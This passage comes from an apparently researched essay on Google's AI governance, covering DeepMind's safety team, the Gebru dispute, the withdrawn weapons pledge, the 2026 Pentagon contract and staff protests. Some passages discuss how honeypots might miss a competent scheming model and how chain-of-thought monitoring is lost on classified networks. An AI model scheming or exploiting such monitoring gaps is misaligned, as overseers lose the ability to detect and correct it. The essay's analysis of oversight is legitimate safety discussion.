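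Other members set traps, called honeypots, that give a model a realistic chance to sabotage something. Shah and Farquhar doubt that these would catch a very competent schemer, though honeypots may catch an early, clumsy one. Amplified oversight is meant to let weak supervisors train much stronger systems, mostly by having AIs debate each other in front of a judge. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had focused heavily on a technique called sparse autoencoders, but they moved most of their effort elsewhere after it gave mainly negative results on practical tasks.

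The team used to avoid working on Gemini's everyday problems because it thought they were poor analogies for future dangers. It now expects that models like the current ones may soon help build their successors, so it has started a line of work called deep alignment, which applies its methods in Gemini's training. Farquhar and Shah admit that their focus on future systems probably made them late to start some useful work on existing ones.

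This research programme treats losing control as harmful, but any laboratory that hired people worried about losing control and let them choose their own projects, as Shah largely does, would probably produce a similar one. The programme is therefore better evidence of the researchers' beliefs than of those of Google's leaders, who decide how many such people to hire and whether to take their advice.

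### Gebru and Mitchell

Google's best-known dispute with its own researchers involved the leaders of its Ethical AI team and was not about AGI. Margaret Mitchell started the team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-lead in 2018. They studied how AI systems can treat some groups of people worse than others. With several colleagues, they also proposed the *model card*, a document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Google and its rivals now publish model cards for their main models.

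In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper argued that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from the internet, and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for understanding. Google was building such models for its products. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

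Gebru asked who had objected to the paper and why. She set conditions for removing her name and wrote that if Google couldn't meet them, she would agree on a date for leaving. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, attacking Google's record on diversity and telling colleagues that their efforts to improve it made no difference. On December 2, 2020, Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and that parts of her email to the group were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

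Gebru says that Google fired her. Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. Her account seems closer to the truth, since she had offered to negotiate a leaving date and Google decided to make her leave immediately instead. But she had given Google an ultimatum, which it didn't have to accept.

They also disagreed about the paper. Dean said Google's reviewers had one day to check it instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If Le Roux and Gebru's team were right, Google held Gebru to a stricter standard than other people, though Dean's criticisms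 of the paper could still have been correct. About 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Pichai apologised a week later for the distrust her departure had caused, but he didn't say Google had been wrong to end her employment.

Mitchell criticised the decision publicly. Google locked her out of her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had used a script to search her messages for examples of how Google had mistreated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, because she could have broken Google's rules while collecting evidence of real mistreatment.

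Google kept the group and put it under new management. In February 2021 it asked Marian Croak, an engineer and vice president, to lead a larger centre for responsible AI that included the Ethical AI team. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April. In May Croak said Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. Two more members of the group later joined the independent research institute that Gebru founded. Google was still willing to fund ethics research, but its remaining researchers had good reason to hesitate before criticising an important product.

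Page and Brin have no role in the public accounts given by Gebru, Mitchell, Dean and Pichai. Both founders had given up their executive posts a year before Gebru left, and managers in Google's research division made the decisions. Gebru considers talk of superintelligence a distraction from the harm that AI companies already do. Her departure therefore does not show whether Google's leaders feared or welcomed digital successors.

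### Hinton's resignation

Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk about the danger that machines could take control from people. He had worked there part-time for ten years, since Google won the auction for his small company. In May 2023, aged 75, he told the New York Times that he had resigned and that a part of him regretted his life's work. He had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, but no longer thought it would take that long.

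The newspaper's article gave some readers the impression that Hinton had left so he could criticise Google. He corrected this the same day, writing that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". He also said that he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

Hinton is an unusually good witness because he knew the company from inside, shared the fear that Page reportedly dismissed, and no longer needed to please his employer. His praise is significant evidence against the idea that Google was conspicuously reckless before 2023. His complaint was about competition. He thought Google had been a proper steward of the technology until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business, which forced Google to release its own systems faster. Competition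 could explain that change even if nobody at Google welcomed digital successors. Hinton's account doesn't cover anything Google has done since, and in 2025 he criticised the company for changing its position on military AI.

### Who reviews the models

In March 2019, while Page was Alphabet's chief executive, Google announced a purely advisory council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council after about a week, before it had met, and did not replace it.

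Since then, most of the reviewers have been Google's own managers. Senior executives sit on the Advanced Technology Review Council, which Hassabis offered his staff in 2021 as a substitute for independence. Google DeepMind also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which compares projects with the company's AI Principles. In 2025 its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility. Legg led a separate AGI Safety Council, which advised on extreme risks. Google publishes little about the councils' decisions, so it is difficult to tell whether they have ever stopped anything.

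Google also had a smaller group of about 30 people, called Responsible Innovation, that reviewed products against the AI Principles. Wired reported in January 2024 that the group's leader had left the post and that Google was splitting up the group. Google said that most members had moved to trust and safety and that it had cut no jobs.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that his team can't veto a model. If he thinks a launch would be unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, and if she agrees she can recommend against it. Pichai can overrule them both. Dragan began as head of safety and now also helps lead Gemini's post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The second job gives her much more influence over what Google releases. It also makes her responsible for getting Gemini finished, which gives her a reason not to delay it.

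Shah objects to the idea that his team needs a weapon against the rest of the company. He sees his job as giving decision-makers the right information, and he prefers outside expert auditors to rigid promises written in advance. Such auditors would be a real check only if Google gave them enough access and had to respond to their findings. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat stronger on paper, because in 2024 it gave a board committee of non-management directors the power to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were resolved.

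In the same interview, Shah gave a mundane reason why safety work can lose out to other priorities. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speed, language support and following instructions, and a change that improves one often damages another. Google therefore makes only a few safety changes at a time. He thinks the company cares about safety, but he advises outsiders to treat it as apathetic and bring it proposals that are simple, need few resources and are unlikely to break anything else. A critic who saw only the results could easily mistake these constraints for indifference to human survival.

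### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best available figures for OpenAI come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people had once worked on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in late 2023 and 1,700 by September 2024, so their share fell from nearly 4 percent to about 1 percent. Kokotajlo was estimating from memory, and he had resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's conduct. But other evidence points to a decline too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working to align superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, who had earlier worked on safety at DeepMind, complained that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had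 "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Anthropic's safety staff is harder to count, but Shah wrote in 2025 that its safety team was probably substantially larger than his own. Anthropic then had about a thousand employees, so even a team of 30 to 50 would have been 3 to 5 percent of the company, several times Google DeepMind's share.

None of these numbers is very reliable. Companies define safety work differently, people change jobs quickly, and most of the estimates come from current or former employees with strong opinions. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside survey, includes staff who ban abusive accounts and train Gemini to refuse requests among the laboratory's safety teams. The 2024 count of 30 to 50 left out much of that work. Including it would make Google's investment in safety look much larger, but the number of alignment researchers would be the same.

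It is also unclear whether to compare the companies' total safety staff or the share of employees who work on safety. An alignment method works equally well whether its developer employs one thousand people or six thousand, which favours comparing totals. But the same few dozen people have much more to review at a company that puts AI into search, email, phones and cloud services, which favours comparing shares. In August 2024 Google DeepMind had roughly two to three times as many people working on AGI safety as OpenAI, but the two companies had similar shares of staff doing this work. Anthropic was probably ahead of both by either measure. The ranking by output was slightly different. Shah found that his team and Anthropic had published similar numbers of AGI safety papers over 2023 and 2024, while OpenAI had published fewer. He called this count a "very dumb baseline" because it ignores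 the papers' quality and any work the companies do not publish.

Google DeepMind's share is smaller than Anthropic's, as one would expect if Google's leaders worried less about losing control. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety, so nearly any other company would compare poorly. OpenAI, whose chief executive had publicly warned that AI could end humanity, reached about the same share as Google. Shah is also less alarmed than many of his colleagues elsewhere. He sees no compelling argument that AI systems will turn against people by default, and he told 80,000 Hours that models may quite plausibly never become misaligned. A head of safety with those views might ask for fewer people than Anthropic would hire, whatever Page believed.

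## The weapons pledge, from its adoption in 2018 to the Pentagon contract of 2026

Google's staff have protested over military work more often, and in larger numbers, than over the risk of losing control of AI. Their protests in 2018 led Google to promise not to build AI for weapons. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply Gemini for the Pentagon's classified work.

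### Project Maven

American drones film far more than military analysts can watch. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people, vehicles and buildings in the footage, and Google agreed to supply some of the software. Google called its part non-offensive, because the system only flagged images for a person to examine. Critics answered that the military used such footage to choose targets, so better software would help it kill people.

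Many employees first heard of the contract from the press in March 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter asking Pichai to cancel it, and several resigned. Google's leaders at first resisted, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. In June, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that Google would let the contract expire in 2019. The contract was worth only a few million dollars, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Palantir, a data company with many military customers, took over the work, and its Maven business has since grown to $13 billion.

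Brin defended the contract at a company meeting that May. According to The New York Times, he said he had discussed Maven extensively with Page and Pichai, and thought it better for peace if the world's armed forces worked with international companies like Google than only with nationalistic defence contractors. This argument is debatable, but it concerns relations between human governments, not digital successors. Google gave up the contract within about a week of his remarks, so the staff apparently had more influence on the decision than he did.

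### What Google ruled out in 2018

Pichai published the AI Principles on June 7, 2018, six days after Greene's announcement. They listed seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of work that Google would not do. The weapons and surveillance items on the second list made up the *weapons pledge*.

| Ruled out in 2018 | What the wording still allowed | What Google put in its place in 2025 |
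|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Risky work, if Google believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | A similar weighing of benefits and risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people | General software that an army also uses, and military work unrelated to injuring people | No specific commitment |
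| Technologies for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Surveillance within those norms, which Google did not define | No specific commitment |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights | Technologies with a lawful purpose that a customer then abuses | A promise of oversight and checks in line with those principles |

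Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The words "principal purpose" were so vague that it isn't clear they would have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the software's main purpose was to sort video and that a person made every later decision. An opponent could have replied that sorting video for people who choose targets directly facilitates injury. Both readings are reasonable, and Google reserved the right to choose between them.

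In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the pledge may not have been decisive. Google later became more willing to take such work. In 2021 it and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, and in December 2022 Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The weapons pledge was in force throughout, but its wording didn't rule out renting general-purpose computers that could run either a payroll or a targeting system, though many of the 2018 protesters had expected it to.

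### The council that never met

On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, announced the outside advisory council that soon collapsed after the petition against Kay Coles James. Walker said its eight members would consider hard cases under the AI Principles, including facial recognition. They included a philosopher, a former U.S. deputy secretary of state and several computer scientists. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days.

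Google also had trouble finding outsiders for the council whom its staff would trust on weapons. One member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a company that made drone systems and had worked on drones for the US military, which annoyed people who had campaigned against Maven a year earlier. Google cancelled the council on April 4, saying it couldn't work as intended in the current environment.

Even without the power to overrule Google, the council would have given someone outside the company a reason to ask, in 2021 or 2025, whether Google was keeping its pledge. After April 2019, Google's managers wrote and interpreted the rules and could repeal them.

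### The new principles of February 4, 2025

Hassabis announced the new principles with James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society. The new principles replaced the old aims with three broad headings (bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration) and dropped the list of work that Google would not do.

Hassabis and Manyika gave two main reasons in their announcement. AI had changed since 2018 from a research subject into a general technology that billions of people used. They also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and believed that democracies should lead in AI. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

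This is a reasonable argument against refusing all military work. If an authoritarian state arms itself with AI and its democratic neighbours can't, their good intentions won't protect them. But Google had never refused all military work, and a company can help a democracy with missile defence, translation and cybersecurity while declining to supply software that selects human targets by itself. The argument is weaker still for surveillance, since the old rule applied only to surveillance that violated international norms, and a democracy shouldn't need surveillance of that kind to keep up with a dictatorship.

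Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles" and that the test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis couldn't have removed the prohibitions without changing anything. Turner's argument is stronger. The old text did weigh benefits against risks, but it did so for the general category of harmful technologies. It listed weapons separately, and Google could not set that entry aside by finding that a particular weapon would do more good than harm.

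Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team in 2021, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Google did at least change its rules publicly instead of quietly stretching the old ones, but people rely on a pledge mainly because they expect it to hold when breaking it becomes profitable.

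Other AI companies had already moved toward military work. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic arranged with Palantir to offer them Claude.

### The Pentagon's demand in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their models. Its officials said they did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but they would not let a private company have the final say over how the military used what it bought.

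This rests on a serious principle. Voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and a general shouldn't have to ask a supplier for permission in the middle of a war. However, suppliers often refuse sales without gaining control of the government, and Congress has not passed the laws that would make a limit to "lawful" uses reassuring. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can already buy people's data from commercial brokers and have AI assemble it, which amounts in practice to mass surveillance. The rule that people must exercise judgment over autonomous weapons is largely the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change.

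Anthropic already worked with the military, but it refused to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously applied only to foreign companies. Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and a judge in one of them called the label illegal retaliation. In late April the military was still using Claude while the cases continued, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

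OpenAI announced a deal on the day that Anthropic's deadline expired. It claimed to have kept the same two limits as Anthropic, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Musk's xAI also agreed to all lawful uses, but drew much less protest.

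### The contract for classified networks

Google was already supplying Gemini for unclassified military work. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a service built on Gemini, in December 2025, and Google added AI agents for the Pentagon's workforce of three million in March 2026. The agreement reported on April 27 and 28 extended Gemini's use to classified networks, where the military plans missions, analyses intelligence and selects targets.

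A news site, The Information, reported the agreement first, and much of what the public knows about its wording comes from there.

| Reported term | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" | A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, and an unnamed source did so to Axios |
| Google provides access to its models for classified work | Google's own statement refers to classified projects and to access to its commercial models |
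| The system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, and should not be used for them | The wording rests on The Information. Google has publicly expressed the same wish |
| Google has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions | The Information only |
| Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request | The Information only |

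The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes at length a statement in which Google neither repeats nor disputes the last two terms. The Next Web writes that Google confirmed the deal and its terms, which goes further than the statement. Turner posted that Google couldn't veto uses and had agreed to change its filters, but he had learned of the deal from a group chat, so he was probably relying on the same report. No company involved has denied the terms, and lawyers have discussed them as genuine. The reported terms are probably accurate, but an unpublished clause could qualify them.

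If the reported terms are accurate, their limits on weapons and surveillance are very weak. Experts told Nolan that the phrase "should not be used for" places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. The terms also don't define "appropriate" oversight. A campaign group quoted by Axios wants Congress to guarantee the person supervising a weapon at least five seconds to think, arguing that anyone with less time is merely a rubber stamp. Under Google's wording, a system that gave its operator one second might still count as supervised.

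Google also can't check how the military uses Gemini. The classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google's staff don't see what soldiers ask or what they do with the answers. This undermines the contract and also Google's own principles, because Google says it weighs the benefits of its work against the risks, and it can't do that for uses it doesn't know about.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon wouldn't use the company's models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. He also read Google's terms as requiring it to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker"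 on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might undo its assurances.

Turner also worries about loss of control. Google's safety researchers rely heavily on monitoring a model's chain of thought. They can't do this on a classified network, and the military doesn't have trained people who would do it by default. A scheming AI would therefore be less closely supervised there than almost anywhere else, while being close to people and machines with enormous power. The military could hire and train its own monitors, and today's Gemini may not scheme at all. But the problem will get worse if Google keeps supplying more capable models on these terms, and it would exist even if every soldier used Gemini lawfully.

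### Google's defence and the drone contest

Google said it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security, in areas such as logistics, translation, cybersecurity and vehicle maintenance. It said that providing access to its ordinary commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to do this. It said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

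The best point in its favour is that Gemini is a general product. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too big and too slow to run inside a drone. He was more concerned about the precedent, since a company that has handed over one model with few conditions will find it hard to insist on stricter ones when it has a more dangerous model to sell. Google also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing, because the government had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers.

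Google had turned down some military work earlier in the year. It had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones with spoken commands such as "left", but on February 11, 2026, it told the government that it was withdrawing. The Next Web reports that Google officially cited a lack of resources, but that records seen by Bloomberg showed the decision followed an internal ethics review.

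So a review inside Google may have stopped a weapons project even after the company had dropped its weapons pledge. Google seems to have applied roughly the old distinction, refusing to build technology specially for weapons while selling general technology that might end up in them. This distinction makes some moral sense, since a company that designs a rifle is more responsible for a shooting than one that sells steel. But unlike steel, a general AI model can do many specialised jobs, including reading ten thousand intercepted messages and suggesting whom to shoot, so a rule against building specialised weapons excludes less each year.

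Google didn't announce the withdrawal or give its ethical reasons, so it got no public credit for restraint and set no example for other companies. Outsiders still don't know who took part in the review or what standard they applied.

### The open letter

On April 27, the day before Google's statement, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise prevent harmful uses, because it wouldn't know about them. The Next Web counted more than 580 signatures then, including more than 20 from directors and vice presidents. The Washington Examiner reported more than 600 by April 28, and a researcher quoted in Nolan's May 4 article said there were about a thousand. A third of the early signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

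That was still only a quarter of the signatures on the Maven letter, from a company that had more than doubled in size. Employees had months to sign the Maven letter, but this one reached Pichai when the deal was practically done. Google had never told its staff that it was negotiating, and some hadn't heard of the letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from that revolt and closed many of the internal mailing lists used to organise it. Layoffs had also made employees more cautious about losing their jobs.

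Google also had more to lose by giving in to objections in 2026 than in 2018, when it abandoned a small contract at little risk. Its competitors had already signed, and a refusal might have brought the kind of punishment that Anthropic received.

### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner began his campaign in January, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to their department. By late February he was trying to prevent a Pentagon deal. He didn't expect mass protest to work, since Google had ignored large petitions before. He thought Pichai would worry more if a few irreplaceable people threatened to leave than if a hundred ordinary engineers did, and he considered Dean the most irreplaceable.

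Turner therefore addressed his petition to Dean and collected about 250 signatures from Google's AI staff in roughly two days. In March Dean signed a brief that AI researchers submitted to the court in support of Anthropic, which set him apart from Google's other senior executives. According to the New York Times, the Google signatures made some Pentagon officials worry that the company might back out of a deal, as it had with Maven. Turner and Dean had lunch on March 17. Turner hoped Dean would threaten to resign but believes he never did.

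Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal. Its contract terms would have ruled out targeting without human control and the profiling of whole populations, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A seven-person review body, with two members from Google Cloud, would have advised on contracts and could have delayed one for at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the AI staff would have learned of this in an annual report.

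The proposal was modest, since it gave no outsider a veto and left the final decision to management. Turner sent it to Hassabis, who referred him to senior policy staff. They passed him to more junior colleagues and never told him their conclusion. He resigned after Google signed and left on June 9.

Turner infers that Dean can't have pushed very hard, because otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. He similarly challenges Hassabis's belief that having a trusted person involved in decisions achieves more than formal rules, asking what Hassabis's involvement achieved when it mattered. These are fair questions, but the inferences are uncertain. The Pentagon insisted on its terms with everyone, and Turner himself accepts that it would have rejected his proposed terms. An executive could have argued fiercely in private and failed. Only walking away would certainly have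 kept Google out, and it isn't clear that even Dean could have persuaded Pichai to do that.

### The 2018 promise by Hassabis and Dean

Hassabis has said that a ban on military use was a condition of DeepMind's sale in 2014. In 2018 he, his co-founders and Dean signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute not to take part in or "support" the making, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind also signed it as a company.

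Hassabis can say he has kept this promise. Google isn't building such weapons, it left the drone contest, and it has told the Pentagon it doesn't want Gemini used in weapons without human oversight. Turner replies that a person who supplies a powerful technology to a customer who wants autonomous weapons, and gives up any right to object, is supporting the development of those weapons whether or not he sees them. He thinks signatories should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit they no longer stand by it, or leave.

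His argument is strongest as a demand for a public explanation of what became of the pledge, which signatories should give because they made the promise so publicly. People can reasonably disagree about whether "support" covers selling a general tool. A signatory may also have honestly changed his mind since 2018, which was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and when AI mattered far less to armies. Dean left Google in August but has not publicly attributed his departure to the contract.

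Musk, who accused Page of caring too little about humans, signed the same pledge, and his company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms two months before Google did. This is a good reason not to treat military contracts as a test of anyone's loyalty to humanity.

### Later resignations

Two more Google DeepMind researchers resigned publicly in October 2026. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, left over the company's military work. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on making electricity grids more efficient. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Project Nimbus disturbed her and that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal, using up sick leave and holiday. She objected to what people were already doing with AI, while many other researchers who quit AI companies that autumn feared that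 it would turn against humanity.

Kirsch and Liguori also revealed that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. This matters for safety as well as protest, because employees who see a danger may be afraid to describe it. British law voids such a clause if it would stop someone disclosing certain serious dangers or crimes, but a nervous employee may not want to test that in court. A Google executive told staff on October 30 that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, and on November 3 Google said it had removed the lifelong part from contracts for new staff. Existing contracts didn't change, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that a month later Google was considering changing those too.

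### The union drive

Some London staff concluded that letters and resignations were not enough. In April, Communication Workers Union members at Google DeepMind voted 98 percent in favour of seeking formal recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. On May 5 they asked Google to recognise their union and another, Unite, as representatives of at least 1,000 people.

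They wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the Israeli and American militaries and to restore the weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds. Two of these demands were for things that DeepMind's founders or Google had once promised.

Several headlines said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no such vote, which was right in the sense that only existing union members had taken part. Their 98 percent result is therefore weak evidence of what other staff thought.

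Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that on May 20 Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to the mediated talks. The talks went badly, and a union official said management had left them to the personnel department, which treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't.

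On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot, according to a WIRED report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). If staff vote in favour, the law will require Google to recognise the unions. On December 1 Steinhorn, who is sympathetic to the organisers, wrote that the vote was coming soon and would cover 1,200 people. The date of the vote was not public.

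A victory might not give the staff what they most want. Google argues that they could bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts the company signs. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits a union's influence to matters such as working conditions. Of the staff's demands, an individual right to refuse certain work is the closest to a normal working condition and may be the most achievable. The unions could also gain more influence than the law guarantees, because Google can't easily replace the people who build Gemini and badly wants to keep them. Organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve Gemini significantly.

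### Who decided

Greene announced the end of Maven, and Pichai published the pledge that followed. Hassabis and Manyika put their names to the pledge's removal. Employees addressed their letter about the classified contract to Pichai, who had the authority to refuse the deal, though Google hasn't said who negotiated or approved it. Hassabis and Dean were senior enough to object, but it isn't known whether they did.

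Pichai at least consulted Page and Brin in 2018, if Brin described the discussions accurately. As Alphabet's chief executive at the time, Page was also responsible for both the contract and the pledge. Nolan, The Next Web and the Washington Examiner don't mention either founder in their accounts of the 2026 deal. Neither does Turner, although he spent months looking for anyone who could stop it and approached executives he had never met. Page and Brin could have been consulted without his knowledge, and they could have objected as controlling shareholders, but there is no evidence that either happened.

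Page's reported philosophy also gives no reason to expect these decisions. According to Tegmark, Page feared a military takeover of AI and wanted digital minds to be free. A contract that lets a government use Gemini for any lawful purpose and have its safety filters adjusted on request gives an AI system no freedom. If Page still holds those views, he has his own reasons to dislike the contract.

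## Page's and Brin's part in Google's AI work since 2019

Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in December 2019 but kept their board seats and controlling votes. Brin has since become one of the most influential people working on Gemini, although he still has no executive title. He is prominent in accounts of how Google builds Gemini, while Page's part is much harder to see. Both founders are absent from most accounts of Google's Pentagon contract.

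### The chatbots Google didn't release

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern chatbots. According to the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), Brin told a Stanford audience that Google "for sure messed up" because it didn't take the discovery seriously enough or buy enough computing power to build on it. He said the company was also "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things", and he praised OpenAI for going ahead.

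Page and Brin were still running Alphabet for the first two and a half years after the transformer paper. Musk says that Page wanted digital superintelligence as soon as possible, yet Page's company underinvested in the transformer, even though it was the right technology and the company had plenty of money. Page may have been betting on DeepMind, which was pursuing AGI by other methods at great expense. But Brin's account suggests that Google's leaders failed to recognise the transformer's importance, more than that they were rushing to build a digital successor.

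Google remained reluctant to release chatbots well after its founders had stepped back. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, and his colleague Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot called Meena, which Google described publicly in January 2020 but did not release. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had repeatedly refused to release their chatbot, saying it didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

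Safety in this sense mostly meant stopping a chatbot from saying something false or offensive. Google had more to lose from such mistakes than a start-up did, because people trusted its search engine and most of the company's revenue came from advertising. Hinton later praised Google as a proper steward of the technology in these years, while Brin attributes much the same conduct to fear. Brin was speaking after three years of trying to catch up with OpenAI, so he had reason to remember the caution as timidity.

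Page and Brin, as controlling shareholders, could have replaced the managers responsible for this restraint, but they let the cautious policy continue. Perhaps they agreed with it, or perhaps they weren't paying much attention. Brin said only that "we" were too scared, without saying who had made the decision, so it isn't clear that the founders deserve credit for it. Nor is the episode evidence that either of them was worried about losing control of AI.

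### The alarm of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Nolan recalls that Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Pichai had invited Page and Brin to several meetings with executives in December. They reviewed Google's strategy for AI products, approved plans to put more chatbot features into search, and suggested ideas of their own.

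This is important evidence about Page because it shows that he had a direct say in Google's AI products three years after he left his job. The newspaper also saw a presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. It did not attribute that change to Page or Brin. Pichai had invited them, and any chief executive whose main business seemed threatened would have wanted to move faster.

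### Brin's return

Brin told the Stanford audience that he had retired planning to sit in cafés and study physics, but the pandemic closed the cafés about a month later. He felt himself "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When a few employees went back to the office, he began joining them occasionally, then spent more and more time on the project that became Gemini.

By 2023 Brin was at the office three or four days a week, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*. He worked with researchers, held weekly discussions of new AI papers and helped with some hiring. Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*, attributes his return to ChatGPT and the rush that followed it. Brin himself emphasises the science. In a May 2025 interview, he called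 AI the most exciting thing of his life, "just technologically" (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Sergey Brin’s Interview at All-In Live from Miami*). Boredom, curiosity and rivalry are all believable reasons for a computer scientist to go back to work, and none of them depends on a view about digital successors.

The best-known hire linked to Brin is Shazeer, whom Google had lost partly because of its caution. In 2024 Google agreed to pay about $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back to help lead Gemini. The Wall Street Journal reported that Brin had been instrumental in the deal. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after his return.

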